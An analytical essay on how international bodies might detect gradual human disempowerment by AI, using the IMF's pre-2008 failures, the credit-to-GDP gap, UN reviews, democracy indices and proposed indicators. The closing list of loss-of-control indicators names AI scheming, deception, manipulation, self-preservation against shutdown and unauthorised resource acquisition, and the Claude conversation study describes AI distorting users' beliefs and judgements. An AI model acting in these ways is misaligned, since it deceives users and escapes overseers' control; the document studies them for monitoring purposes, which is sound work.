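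In its two flagship reports of April 2006, the IMF played down the growing share of unconventional American mortgages. It reasoned that a slower housing market would probably do little damage to the financial sector, because defaults had historically been low and lenders had sold many of the loans to investors.

Calm markets can also lead a bank to take more risk without breaking its own rules. Suppose a bank lets a trading desk hold any position whose value typically moves by no more than $10 million a day. If prices typically move by 2% a day, the desk can hold $500 million. If markets calm and prices move by only 1%, it can hold $1 billion. The bank's measured risk has not changed, but a sudden 10% fall in prices would now cost $100 million instead of $50 million.

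Borio and White reported a similar pattern for whole economies. Japan, the Nordic countries and several East Asian countries all grew quickly and fairly steadily for long periods before their banking crises. The booms that improved the figures also created the danger, so good figures could not show that a boom was safe.

Relative disempowerment could produce the same confusion. In the earlier toy model, automation raises people's income but shrinks their share of spending, so an official could mistake rising household income for proof that nothing is wrong.

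An important difference is that household income figures would be accurate during gradual disempowerment, since people really would be richer. Default rates gave officials in 2006 the wrong impression of risk, which they already cared about, so they needed a better measure of it. Officials facing gradual disempowerment would first have to agree that influence matters separately from income.

### Why the IMF missed it

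After the 2008 financial crisis, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office interviewed staff and national officials and reviewed internal documents to assess whether the IMF had identified the growing risks and warned its members about them. It found several reasons why the IMF had not done so. It did not blame the IMF for failing to predict when the crisis would happen.

One was groupthink. Most of the staff were macroeconomists who believed that market discipline would keep large banks out of serious trouble and that crises were unlikely in rich countries. Their favourite models represented banks and asset markets only crudely. They paid less attention to financial specialists, some of whom could have told them what the models left out.

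The evaluators also suspected what they called intellectual capture. The American and British authorities employed many excellent economists and had far more data about their banks, so IMF staff deferred to them, "sometimes in awe", without being bribed or threatened. An AI panel could face a stronger version of this problem, since most of the people who best understand the most advanced models work for the companies that sell them.

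IMF departments shared little with each other. Almost half of the surveyed economists in departments that handled individual countries said they seldom or never used the *Global Financial Stability Report*. Rajan's warning did not change the IMF's work programme, despite his position. Some staff told the evaluators that others in the IMF had objected to his taking the lead on financial issues. In the spoken version, *The Greenspan Era* (2005), he had presented the warning as his personal view, and the IMF seems not to have adopted it.

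Many staff were also reluctant to challenge the IMF's largest members, though they were more willing to be blunt with smaller countries. Some thought that expressing a strongly contrary view could ruin their careers, and one said of the big shareholders, "you're owned by these governments". The evaluators concluded that, apart from this self-censorship, political pressure was not a major factor. Staff reported no overt American pressure to change their messages.

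One episode in the IMF's own monitoring fits this account. In 2001 the IMF started a Vulnerability Exercise to find emerging economies at risk of a crisis. Using data from September 2007, the exercise rated every emerging economy that later asked for an IMF programme as medium or high vulnerability. Some senior staff and board members had suggested including rich countries as early as 2003. The IMF left them out, and some staff later said this was because telling those governments would have been uncomfortable. In 2009 staff applied a new version to data from 2006, and it flagged the United States, Britain and Iceland. They had designed that version after the crisis, so the result is only weak evidence that an earlier one would have worked.

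When the crisis began, the IMF also had no full assessment of the financial system of the United States, the country at its centre. Since 1999 it had offered countries a detailed review called the Financial Sector Assessment Program, and between 2004 and 2007 it repeatedly asked to carry one out in the United States, but the American authorities did not agree.

Assessments elsewhere were not much use, which weakens the case for blaming the crisis partly on this refusal. A follow-up in Britain in 2006 noted rising subprime lending but still judged the banking system one of the strongest among advanced economies. In Iceland, where banks' assets had grown from about 100% of GDP in 2003 to almost 1,000%, an update in August 2008 reported that stress tests suggested a resilient system. The country's three largest banks failed that October. Some officials and IMF staff later thought that such tests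 might have encouraged complacency, because nobody had explained what the tests omitted.

In its reply to the evaluation, the IMF (2011) accepted that it had failed to call attention to the build-up of risk, but complained that the evaluators had given too little weight to national regulators' refusal to share data on the largest banks. The evaluators had treated missing data as a lesser cause, and their argument is stronger. In April 2008, the IMF estimated that losses could reach $1 trillion without any data that had previously been unavailable to it. It had also praised the American financial system on the basis of the same incomplete information. Still, national officials told the IMF Independent Evaluation Office that the IMF had done no worse than others in foreseeing the crisis.

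### The credit-to-GDP gap

After the crisis, regulators turned Borio and Lowe's indicator into a rule. The credit-to-GDP gap is the ratio of private borrowing to GDP, minus the ratio's slow-moving trend. If y is the ratio and τ the trend, a standard method chooses the trend that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ(yₜ − τₜ)² + λ Σ[(τₜ₊₁ − τₜ) − (τₜ − τₜ₋₁)]²

The first part keeps the trend close to the data, and the second penalises bends in the trend. A larger λ increases that penalty, so the trend changes direction more slowly. Economists studying ordinary business cycles usually set λ at 1,600 for quarterly data, but for credit they use 400,000, because credit booms last much longer. Each quarter they recalculate the trend using only the data available at the time, as a regulator would have to.

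Under the Basel III rules of 2010, the gap guides how much extra capital banks must hold. The extra buffer starts when the gap reaches 2 percentage points and rises in a straight line to 2.5% of risk-weighted assets at a gap of 10. (Risk-weighting counts safer assets at less than their full value.) Between those points:

buffer = 2.5% × (gap − 2) / 8

If borrowing equals 156% of GDP and the trend is 150%, the gap is 6 points and the buffer is 1.25%. A bank with $400 billion of risk-weighted assets would then need another $5 billion of capital. National regulators may depart from the formula if they have good reason.

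The gap is attractive because it ignores how safe loans appear to be, so low default rates cannot reduce it. They can still weaken the buffer, because a bank that models its mortgages as safer may report smaller risk-weighted assets. If the bank's risk-weighted assets fell to $300 billion, the same gap would require a buffer of only $3.75 billion.

The credit-to-GDP gap had a mixed record around 2008. Spain's gap was far above 10 points before its property crash. Germany's was below zero, yet the German government had to rescue banks that had bought American mortgage securities. The gap measures borrowing within a country, so it could not reflect the risk those banks had taken on abroad.

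The economists Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl found that later revisions to the American credit-to-GDP gap were as large as the gap itself, mainly because new data changed the estimated trend. Defenders judge the gap by whether the figure available at the time gave useful warning, even if economists later revised it. Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected that the gap often rises when growth is weak, since GDP is in the denominator, so a regulator who followed it mechanically might require banks to hold more capital in a recession. The trend also stays high for years after a boom, which keeps the gap low. Britain's gap was still deeply negative in 2017, when the Bank of England raised the capital buffer for banks based on other evidence.

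A gap of this kind would be a poor measure of gradual disempowerment. Suppose the human share of spending fell from 60% to 12% over thirty years, by 1.6 percentage points a year. The gap would show the start of the decline, but the trend would then bend downwards to follow it. The formula penalises bends in the trend, but a steady decline is a straight line, so the gap would shrink towards zero while people continued to lose influence.

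Borio and Lowe could also choose a threshold because they had 38 crises to test it on. Nobody has a list of societies that lost control to AI, so nobody can calculate how often an indicator of disempowerment would miss a real case or raise a false alarm. Any threshold for such an indicator would need some other justification.

### What followed the crash

The 2008 crash bore out Rajan's warning about three years after he gave it. Until then, each good year had seemed like evidence that he was wrong. A warning about gradual disempowerment could look wrong through thirty prosperous years, and there might never be a single event that confirmed it.

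The crash also forced governments to act. Leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, met two months after Lehman's collapse. In 2009 they replaced the Financial Stability Forum with a stronger Financial Stability Board (FSB). In 2010 the United States completed its first Financial Sector Assessment, and the IMF then made these assessments compulsory for the most important financial centres. Officials had known about many of the IMF's internal weaknesses for over a decade, but reform became urgent only after the crash. A slow loss of human influence might never create that urgency, or might create it only when people could no longer carry out the reforms.

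In 2008, the G20 requested a joint Early Warning Exercise from the IMF and the FSB. Twice a year, the two bodies look for tail risks, or unlikely events that would do great damage (IMF, *Early Warning Exercise (EWE)*, 2023). The IMF (2010) said the exercise was meant to help prevent crises and limit their harm, not to predict their timing. Unlike the older Vulnerability Exercise, it covered rich countries from the start. In *Forewarned Is Forearmed*, Lipsky (2010) hoped it would lead to earlier corrective action and better contingency plans, but called it a work in progress.

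There is little public evidence that the Early Warning Exercise has achieved this. Momani, Brooks and colleagues (2013), in *Strengthening the Early Warning Exercise*, argued that several problems had kept it from reaching its potential, in particular that the IMF and the FSB had not fully benefited from working together. The two organisations present their findings to senior officials in confidence. That may make them more candid about powerful members, but it prevents outsiders from counting how many warnings proved right or wrong, and how many were ignored by governments. Legislators also cannot use a confidential warning to ask why their government has done nothing.

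In 2011, the IMF's Independent Evaluation Office recommended a further safeguard, a risk assessment unit that would report directly to IMF management. Such a unit could raise a concern like Rajan's with management even after the departments had dropped it. This would help less if the managers shared everyone else's assumptions.

The focus on tail risks also suits sudden shocks better than gradual change. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence through ordinary competition rather than a rare shock. Officials running a similar exercise for AI could easily include a week in which every major AI provider failed, but they would have more trouble including a decade in which all the systems worked and ministries stopped training people who could take over from them.

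## Whether international bodies can see disempowerment in their own member states

An international body gets most of its information about a country from that country's government, which also pays part of the body's budget and receives its reports. This works tolerably well for measuring inflation, but less well for measuring how much a government still depends on its citizens, because the officials who answer the questions are part of what the body wants to measure. Suppose an international secretariat asked the benefits ministry in the invented country described earlier whether its staff still understood how it decided claims. The ministry would probably have its AI system draft the answer for an official to sign, and the secretariat would have no way to tell whether the answer was accurate.

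Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They write that "we lack external reference points" for judging how well many social systems still serve people. Four separate obstacles could keep an international body from seeing a loss of influence:

- Governments may not want to report it.
- Officials may not notice it.
- The body's staff and the national delegations may rely on the same AI systems.
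- All the members may drift together, so that no country looks unusual.

### Governments that would rather not report

The UN's Universal Periodic Review is the closest thing to a scheduled examination of how governments treat their people. Each of the 193 member states goes through it every four or five years. The government submits a report, answers other governments' questions in Geneva and receives nonbinding recommendations.

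The review does pick up real differences between countries. Cox (2019), in *State Human Rights Performance and Recommendations under the Universal Periodic Review*, compared the recommendations with independent ratings and found that states with worse records on civil and political rights generally received more of them. But alliances also matter. *Punishment and Politicization in the International Human Rights Regime* (2021) found that governments tend to criticise their adversaries on sensitive issues that undermine a regime's power and legitimacy, and to raise safer topics with their friends. The claim that a government no longer needs its citizens would be among the most sensitive, so a country would probably hear it mostly from its rivals and dismiss it for that reason.

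The review also fails if the government stays away. The United States missed its review in November 2025, and the Human Rights Council moved it to 10 November 2026, when the American delegation was absent again. This made the United States the first member to refuse a whole cycle without even submitting a report, according to dpa-AFX's *US Declines To Take Part In UN Human Rights Review* (2026). The council had information about the country from almost 200 submissions by campaign groups, but said it cannot hold a review without the state's delegation, as The Insider's *США стали первым государством, полностью отказавшимся от проверки в ООН* (2026) reports. It expressed regret and rescheduled the review for January 2027.

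Human Rights Watch's *US Failure to Undergo UN Rights Review Should Not be Tolerated* (2026) calls for consequences, but these are hard to impose on a country that owes 22% of the UN's regular budget. The IMF had a similar but less visible problem before 2008, when it deferred to its largest members.

Still, such failures are rare. The only earlier no-show was Israel in 2013, and it accepted a review ten months later, as Larson (2025) noted after the first American absence. For most of two decades, nearly every government attended, including many with terrible records. Governments will apparently attend an unwelcome review as long as everyone else does, though they may not be candid.

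### Officials who do not notice

A government willing to report a loss of influence might not know that it had occurred. The Foreign Service Journal's *Leading from the Edge* (2026) describes a six-hour contest in which ten teams of American diplomats built ten AI tools, including chatbots for practising negotiations. They needed no software developers and used programs the State Department already had. According to the article, the most consequential innovation is happening at the edge of the department, closest to the work. This is probably a sensible way to innovate, but headquarters may have no list of the tasks that staff have handed over to AI.

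Embassies show how knowledge could disappear in this way. Press specialists, who usually come from the host country, can spend hours reading the local media, writing summaries and translating them. In the Washington International Diplomatic Academy's *How to Use Artificial Intelligence in Diplomacy*, an American official explains that his embassy section now uses ChatGPT, and that his staff must treat its output as a first draft and verify every detail. This safeguard works as long as the person checking the summary could have written it. If the embassy later hired people who had never done the work unaided, the rule would still apply, but their checks would be less reliable.

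Business Standard (2026) raises a similar concern about the AI "second brain" of Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan. The tool could draft briefs, combine country reports and prepare answers for parliament, work that junior diplomats have traditionally done. Junior diplomats presumably learn to judge briefs by writing many of them.

This evidence shows that AI use can spread without a central decision that anyone would think to report, though it doesn't show that any ministry has lost a skill. This obstacle may be the easiest to overcome, since a willing government could audit its own offices, though an unwilling one could use its ignorance as an excuse.

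### The same AI tools in secretariats and delegations

*AI-Powered Diplomacy* (2025), from Harvard's Belfer Center, says diplomats use AI every day to draft speeches and bilateral agreements, prepare briefings and translate. It also lists analysing video of UN Security Council debates as a use. It predicts that AI will remain a tool in diplomats' hands in the short term.

International secretariats also use AI to write. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) estimates that AI helped write 3.1% of the text in UN press releases in early 2023, 10.1% by that autumn and 13.7% by the third quarter of 2024. The figure for UN country teams was between 11% and 14% in most regions, but about 20% in Latin America and the Caribbean. The paper shows that outsiders can estimate an organisation's AI use without asking it. However, these UN figures are two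 years old, and because they cover only press releases, they do not show how far AI influences the UN's private analysis.

Delegations that rely on the same AI model could all make the same mistake. NYU Center on International Cooperation's *Diplomacy in the Age of AI Agents* describes a diplomat who pastes a draft resolution into a chatbot and asks for a summary. Suppose ten delegations each have a person read the draft, and each reader has a 10% chance of missing a harmful clause. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. If all ten instead use the same model, which has a 10% chance of leaving the clause out of its summary, the chance that they all miss it could be one in ten. A secretariat that used the same model to check the delegations' work might also miss the clause.

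Real readers' errors are never fully independent. Delegates attend the same universities and read the same newspapers, and IMF economists shared a blind spot before 2008 that had nothing to do with AI. Governments also have some choice of tools. Manor (2025), in *Leveraging AI in Public Diplomacy*, lists ChatGPT, Mistral, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek among those that foreign ministries were considering, and notes that some ministries hoped to build their own. Global Challenges' *Diplomatic Relations, Artificial Intelligence and Cyber Threats* finds many states trying to do so. National tools would do less to keep errors independent if they ran on the same few underlying models.

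Giving up AI would also have a drawback. *AI Language Models Could Both Help and Harm Equity in Marine Policymaking* (2024) points out that UN officials spend considerable time writing boilerplate and summarizing earlier texts, and that developing countries could especially benefit from help with this work. A small delegation that uses AI to read every document may notice more than one that reads a third of them without it.

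People who use AI can still recognise gradual disempowerment. Kulveit and colleagues disclose that Claude and ChatGPT helped them write and edit their paper on it. Shared AI tools seem able to reinforce a blind spot, but nobody has yet shown that they have created one in an international body.

### Drift that every country shares

If an index of human influence fell from 80 to 60 in every country, the countries' ranking would not change. Comparing each country with its own past would reveal the fall, but only if a score of 80 still meant the same thing. Researchers who measure democracy have argued for years about whether they can keep their scales consistent over time.

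Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, uses more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate over 600 attributes of political life, according to V-Dem Institute's *Democracy Report 2026* (2026). Most of the experts are citizens or residents of the country they rate, so V-Dem can collect scores without going through its government. Usually five to ten experts answer each question, and a statistical model adjusts for unusually harsh or lenient raters.

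V-Dem does report declines that many countries share. Its latest report classes 44 countries, with 41% of the world's population, as moving towards autocracy, according to a summary by Democracy Without Borders. The ten new cases include Italy, the United Kingdom and the United States. The US score for liberal democracy fell by 24% in a single year. These governments seem very unlikely to volunteer such findings about themselves.

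Little and Meng questioned in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024) whether the global decline in democracy was real. They looked for facts that take little judgement to record. Ruling parties had lost elections at a fairly constant rate since the late 1990s, and leaders were not evading term limits more often. More journalists were in jail than in the early 2000s, but fewer had been killed. Little and Meng suggested that gloomy news might have made the experts who rate democracies stricter. They could not rule out a decline so subtle that only experts could detect it, but they thought anyone claiming one should provide better evidence.

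Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, several of whom work on V-Dem, defended it in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding*. They replied that elected leaders now mostly concentrate power gradually, by weakening courts, the press and civil society, and that election results are a poor guide to this. A global trend is hard to see in their data from one year to the next, but over the ten years to 2022, 32 countries clearly declined and only 11 clearly improved. They conceded that their model probably could not correct for all of a country's experts becoming stricter at the same time.

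Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025), in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*, then tested the accusation on 334 V-Dem experts. 88% of them believed that democracy had declined worldwide. Half answered a question about the global trend before rating the trend in their own country, and the other half answered it afterwards. As a comparison, everyone also rated the trend in local restaurant quality. On a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers mean improvement, the average ratings were:

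| Trend in the expert's country | Own country first | Global question first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurant quality | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

Thinking about global democracy apparently made the experts more pessimistic about restaurants but had no clear effect on their views of local democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as a sign that experts can keep their own subject separate from a general mood. But the intervals for the two effects overlap heavily, so the experiment does not establish that the effects differ. Reading one question first is also a weak prompt for pessimism compared with years of bad news. The better evidence for their claim is that the experts' actual V-Dem scores were more closely related to their views of the local trend than of the global one.

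In *Measuring Backsliding with Observables*, Weitzel, Gerring and colleagues used easily observed facts to predict what experts' democracy scores should be. They found a decline that began later and was milder than some of the original indices showed. Democracy has probably declined somewhat, but after decades of work on measuring it, researchers still cannot agree on how much.

Little and Meng worry that experts may become stricter and see a decline that isn't there. With gradual disempowerment, experts would be more likely to become too lenient, since they might get used to AI in government and miss a real decline. V-Dem has a partial remedy. Since 2020, it has asked new experts who rate recent years to rate selected earlier dates as well, going back to 1900. An expert who had just rated a ministry as it was in 2015 might find it harder to call the ministry of 2040 normal.

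A more consistent measure of democracy would not help if it measured the wrong thing. V-Dem's index of electoral democracy combines the right to vote, whether officials are elected, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections. A country could score highly on all five while its elected officials approved whatever their software recommended. Little and Meng's main indicator, whether ruling parties lose elections, would have the same problem, since the winners could have as little influence over the state as the losers did.

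Election observers have a similar limitation. They have recorded some slow changes. In Hungary, for example, observers from the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe reported the ruling party's growing advantage over its rivals at several elections. But observers come by invitation, and they mostly see what happens in public. In Kenya in 2017, foreign observers watched people voting and broadly praised the presidential election. Three weeks later the country's Supreme Court annulled it, largely because of how officials had transmitted the results electronically.

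### Ways around the government

An international body could collect data that does not pass through governments, as V-Dem does. Outsiders can read job advertisements, university course lists and public contracts. These sources would depend less on expert judgement, but the Democratic Erosion Consortium's *A Guide to Measuring Democratic Erosion* (2025) notes that more objective measures may miss what is hard to measure. AI companies can see which tasks their customers delegate, but relying on them might only replace the body's dependence on governments with dependence on AI suppliers.

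Citizens and unions could report to the body directly. People can already complain to UN human rights committees about violations of some treaties. Schoner finds that a country's human rights practices can improve when victims take part and a committee upholds their complaints, even though the rulings are not binding. At the International Labour Organization (ILO), worker and employer delegates vote alongside governments, and unions can file a formal claim that a state is not observing a labour convention it has ratified.

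Complaints depend on people who feel wronged, and a person who gets her benefits faster than before has no reason to complain. An international body could let people report that an ability has been lost, even if the loss hasn't harmed them. For example, a town council could report that nobody on its staff could run the water system by hand. The body should expect many weak or politically motivated reports. Unions might also have lost much of their leverage by the time their reports mattered most.

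Reviewers from other countries would be less attached to the government they examined. However, UChicago News' *When Does Shaming Work?* reports that criticism is most effective when it comes from an ally, but criticising an ally is risky, so governments mostly criticise where it is least likely to help. Choosing reviewers by lot would reduce favouritism. The body could also include some reviewers from less automated countries, who would be more likely to notice that a task no longer involved people, though the government under review might dismiss them as backward.

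Finally, the body could repeat some of its analyses without AI. Each year it might choose 20 country files at random and give them to analysts who worked from the original documents and had not seen the first report. If the AI-assisted reports overlooked a serious concern in 10% of files, the analysts would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of finding at least one such file. If the rate were 1%, the chance would be only 18%. Both figures assume that the analysts would catch whatever the AI had missed in the files they checked.

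This check would be useful mainly for finding errors that the AI made repeatedly. The analysts would need regular practice to stay good at the work, and governments might have used AI to write the documents the analysts read. The comparison would also cost money, and governments would be more tempted to cancel it with each year that the two teams agreed.

### Who the body would be speaking for

A finding that a country's people have lost influence implies that its government no longer answers to them. This is awkward for an international secretariat to say, because it works for governments, including the one it is accusing, and the people it claims to defend did not elect it.

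The UN Charter bars the organisation from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, and how a country runs its benefits office looks like such a matter. Suppose a party promises to automate benefit decisions, wins an election, keeps its promise and wins again. If a panel of foreign experts told these voters they had lost influence, it would be disregarding the best available evidence of what they wanted. If their government then changed course to satisfy the panel, the voters would have lost some influence over their country to the experts.

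Governments sometimes invoke sovereignty for other reasons. Oquendo (2018), in *The Politicization of Human Rights*, examines attacks by Venezuela, Ecuador, Bolivia and Nicaragua on the human rights bodies of the Americas. He finds that these governments are most accurately read as demanding that human rights be open to politics, rather than as defending sovereignty or rejecting particular decisions. The American objections to the Universal Periodic Review are also mixed. The State Department does not recognise the Human Rights Council's authority and accuses it of failing to uphold its own values. Heritage Foundation's *Universal Periodic Review Reflects “Deficiencies” of Human Rights Council* argues that the United States learns nothing from the review, because many of the recommendations copy what human rights organisations have already published. That complaint is fair for a country with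 so many such organisations, but it would apply less to gradual disempowerment, because hardly anyone is compiling a national record of it.

A body could answer the sovereignty objection by holding governments to commitments they have already made. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights gives citizens the right to take part in public affairs, directly or through freely chosen representatives. But China has signed the treaty and not ratified it, so this argument would be weakest against one of the two countries that matter most for AI. A body that measured only losses of influence would also judge democracies more harshly than states whose citizens never had much formal influence.

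Another answer is that automation is not purely a domestic matter, because each country that automates puts pressure on the rest. That is true, but corporate tax cuts also put pressure on other countries, and few governments would let a foreign panel tell them that their voters had chosen the wrong rate. Such pressure is a good reason for governments to discuss automation together, but a weaker reason to let an international body judge one of them.

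The body's most defensible approach would be to report narrower facts and leave the judgement to the country's voters. It might find that a ministry could not pay benefits for a month without its main supplier, or that no official could explain a sample of 50 decisions. Voters might decide that they did not mind, but they would have information they lacked when they voted for automation.

Even this would require access, and governments may be less willing to grant it than they once were. *International Law in the Post-Human Rights Era* argues that human rights had changed the legal definition of sovereignty, but that the age of human rights is over, at least for now. A body would therefore do better to get governments' consent early, while they still see the review as a check on their software suppliers rather than on themselves. A later government could still refuse to take part, but its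 voters would be able to see that it had refused.

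## What could be measured

A review team with full access to a ministry would still have to decide what to count. AI systems and AI-written documents are easy to count, but people can be firmly in charge even when the totals are high. An indicator is a repeated measurement used as evidence of how much influence people retain. It has to track that influence, not just the use of AI, and it has to change while people can still reverse the loss of influence.

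An international body also needs a measure that means the same thing in Brazil as in Japan and stays informative once governments are judged by it. If reviewers judge a government by the share of decisions its officials sign, the government can have officials sign more decisions without reading more of them.

### Money, and who decides how to spend it

Kulveit and colleagues list possible indicators for the economy, politics and culture, but do not test them. As economic baselines, they say that labour has received about 60% of American GDP for over a century and that consumer spending has stayed at around 70%. Statistical offices publish both figures under broadly similar rules, which makes them fairly comparable and hard to fake. Whether labour's share has been stable is disputed. Many economists find that it has fallen by several percentage points in a number of countries since about 1980,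 well before firms used modern AI, so a further fall would not necessarily be due to AI.

The two figures are more informative together. If labour's share fell to 20% while consumer spending stayed at 70%, people would be living largely on capital income and government transfers. They could still influence production through what they buy, but employers would hardly need them. Neither figure shows who makes the decisions. Labour's share includes the salary of an official who approves whatever a model recommends, and consumer spending includes groceries chosen by a household's AI agent.

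Kulveit and colleagues also want statisticians to measure AI's share of GDP separately from labour and capital. That share would be hard to interpret because AI is cheap. Suppose an agency replaces claims staff who cost $50 million a year with a model that does all their work for $1 million. AI's share of GDP could stay small while its share of decisions approached 100%.

Two of their other proposals come closer to measuring influence. One is the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI mainly makes, and the other is the amount AI systems spend without supervision. An auditor could sample 1,000 large payments and check whether a person approved each one. To find out whether approval involves any judgement, she could borrow a method from airport security, where software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans to see whether screeners notice. She might plant 200 wrong recommendations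 among a company's real ones. A reviewer who caught 180 of them would still be exercising control, unlike one who caught 12. The company could cheat only if it learned which recommendations were false. Comparing countries would require planted errors that were equally hard to spot.

### Laws, courts and the effect of votes

Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the complexity of legislation as a sign of whether people can still understand the law. This is a weak proxy, because tax codes were baffling long before AI and a model could write short, clear sentences whose combined effect nobody could predict. A more direct test would be to give thirty legislators a bill they had voted for, describe five invented households and ask what each would pay under it. Few legislators would volunteer, but their staff might if the results were anonymous.

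Kulveit and colleagues would also track the role of AI in legal processes, policy formation and security forces. The share of legislative text that AI drafts is a weak measure by itself, because ministers have always relied on others to write their bills. Adjudication is easier to study because courts keep, or could be required to keep, records of what a model recommended and what the judge decided. But a judge who follows 99% of recommendations may have an excellent model or may have stopped thinking the cases through, so an auditor would need to plant errors here too to tell the difference.

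One possible measure of a government's dependence on people for security work is the number who would have to cooperate for an order to succeed. Clearing a city square might take 400 police officers today and six drone operators in twenty years. The six operators could still refuse, but a government could replace them much more easily than 400 officers. Most governments would keep such numbers secret, but public figures on police and army payrolls could serve as a crude substitute.

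Citizens' effect on outcomes is the most relevant political measure, and researchers have tried to estimate it in work unrelated to AI. *Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) compared survey data with government decisions on 1,779 policy questions and found that average citizens had little influence independent of affluent citizens and interest groups. Critics replied that middle-income and affluent Americans usually want the same policies, which makes their separate influence hard to estimate. Because researchers disagree about how much influence average citizens had to begin with, it would be hard to tell how much AI had taken away. The measure would also miss a loss of influence if AI-written media persuaded citizens to want whatever the government did, since public opinion and policy would still match.

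### The Cultural Human Influence Index

Culture shapes the preferences people use to judge it, so they may not experience a loss of cultural influence as a loss. For this reason, Sahoo (2026), in *Memetic Capture*, proposes measuring it with a Cultural Human Influence Index:

Index = w₁P + w₂S + w₃R + w₄D

The four weights add up to 1, and each part runs from 0 to 1:

- **P, production:** 1 minus the share of people's attention that goes to AI-generated works, averaged across fields such as music and news.
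- **S, selection:** the share of decisions about what to show people that have meaningful human oversight, with more weight for channels that reach more people.
- **R, participation:** time people spend socialising with each other, divided by that time plus the time they spend socialising with AI.
- **D, diversity:** the variety of AI-generated culture divided by the variety of human culture in the same place, capped at 1.

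A weighted sum can hide a collapse in one part. In this invented country, participation has a low weight:

| Part | Weight | Start | Ten years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Production | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Selection | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Participation | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.20 |
| Diversity | 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| **Index** | | **0.660** | **0.665** |

People used to spend 90% of their social time with other people and now spend 20%, yet the index has risen slightly. With equal weights it would have fallen from 0.70 to 0.59.

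Sahoo partly guards against this by requiring regulators to carry out a review if any single part falls by more than a set number of percentage points within twelve months. Whether that works here depends on the limit. Participation fell by 70 points in ten years, or 7 a year if the decline was steady. A limit of 5 points would have triggered a review in the first year, but a limit of 10 would never have done so. Also comparing each part with its starting level would catch such slow declines.

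Citizens' assemblies in each jurisdiction would choose the weights. That is a reasonable way to decide what a community values, but the same score of 0.66 may then describe very different cultures in two countries. International comparisons would have to use the four parts rather than the combined score.

Some of the parts can also produce odd scores. Someone who talks to a neighbour for ten minutes a week and never to an AI gets a perfect participation score. The diversity score, D, can rise because human culture becomes less varied. Sahoo measures variety by Shannon entropy, which is higher when works are spread more evenly over many languages, styles and values. If AI culture scores 2 and human culture 4, D is 0.5, but if human culture narrows to 2, D rises to 1. Sahoo acknowledges that the standard would need recalibrating if AI reduced the diversity of human culture.

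### What 1.5 million conversations show

*Who's in Charge?* has already measured something related in individuals, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, from one week in December 2025. Two of its four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had written the gradual disempowerment paper with Kulveit.

As well as false beliefs and value judgements that are not a person's own, the researchers count actions that do not fit her values as situational disempowerment. A transcript rarely reveals what someone truly values or what she did afterwards. They therefore mostly measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would have one of these effects. It takes three forms:

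- **Reality distortion:** the conversation could give the user false beliefs, for example by confirming that the government is plotting against her.
- **Value judgement distortion:** the user leaves moral judgements to the AI, such as whether she is a good person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over decisions or actions that depend on her values, such as what to write to a partner.

One Claude model screened out conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on each form. In a validation test, more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because confusing moderate with severe would still count as agreement.

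Severe cases were rare. The most common form, reality distortion, occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1,140 in the sample. The other two forms each occurred in more than one conversation in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use.

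The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted false beliefs and acted on them. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that did not fit their values, such as sending a message the AI had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, since few people return to a chatbot to say they regret following its advice.

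Anthropic's summary describes severe disempowerment as a state in which a person's "autonomous judgment is fundamentally compromised". The rating scheme has a lower threshold in at least one respect, because it counts a conversation as severe reality distortion if the AI provides fabricated information. An invented statistic might mislead a user without compromising her general judgement.

The evidence on the trend comes from a different sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users chose to rate between late 2024 and late 2025. Moderate and severe potential became more common over that year, especially from about June, though it stayed below 10%. The rise also appeared within the riskiest subjects, so a shift towards those subjects cannot fully explain it. But as models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have had less reason to rate ordinary conversations, which would leave a larger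 share of troubling ones in the sample. Users may also have become more willing to disclose personal problems. The researchers do not attribute the rise to any single cause.

They also found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. This may matter more for gradual disempowerment than the prevalence figures, since it suggests that people can welcome interactions that weaken their judgement. The main exception was that users who showed signs of having acted against their values gave lower ratings.

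None of this shows whether a society is losing control. The sample covers one company's consumer product and leaves out the automated decisions of firms and ministries. It also treats each conversation separately, so it cannot show how one person's reliance develops over time. More fundamentally, the definition concerns how well someone understands her situation and acts within it, not how much power she has. By this standard, a prisoner can be empowered, and so could a citizen who correctly understood that her vote no longer mattered and spent her time in ways that suited her values. A survey of such citizens' conversations might find no problem.

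### Why loss-of-control indicators watch the wrong side

Other indicators start from the behaviour of the AI. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, adapt a method that intelligence agencies developed to warn of military attacks. They propose seven indicators:

- **Scheming:** pursuing hidden goals while appearing to comply.
- **Manipulation:** exploiting vulnerable users or weak oversight.
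- **Deception:** creating false beliefs in people.
- **Self-preservation:** avoiding shutdown, correction or replacement.
- **Unauthorised resource acquisition:** obtaining access, money or help beyond what the operator allowed.
- **Goal misgeneralisation:** competently pursuing a goal that the developers did not intend.
- **Drift:** gradually losing alignment while in use.

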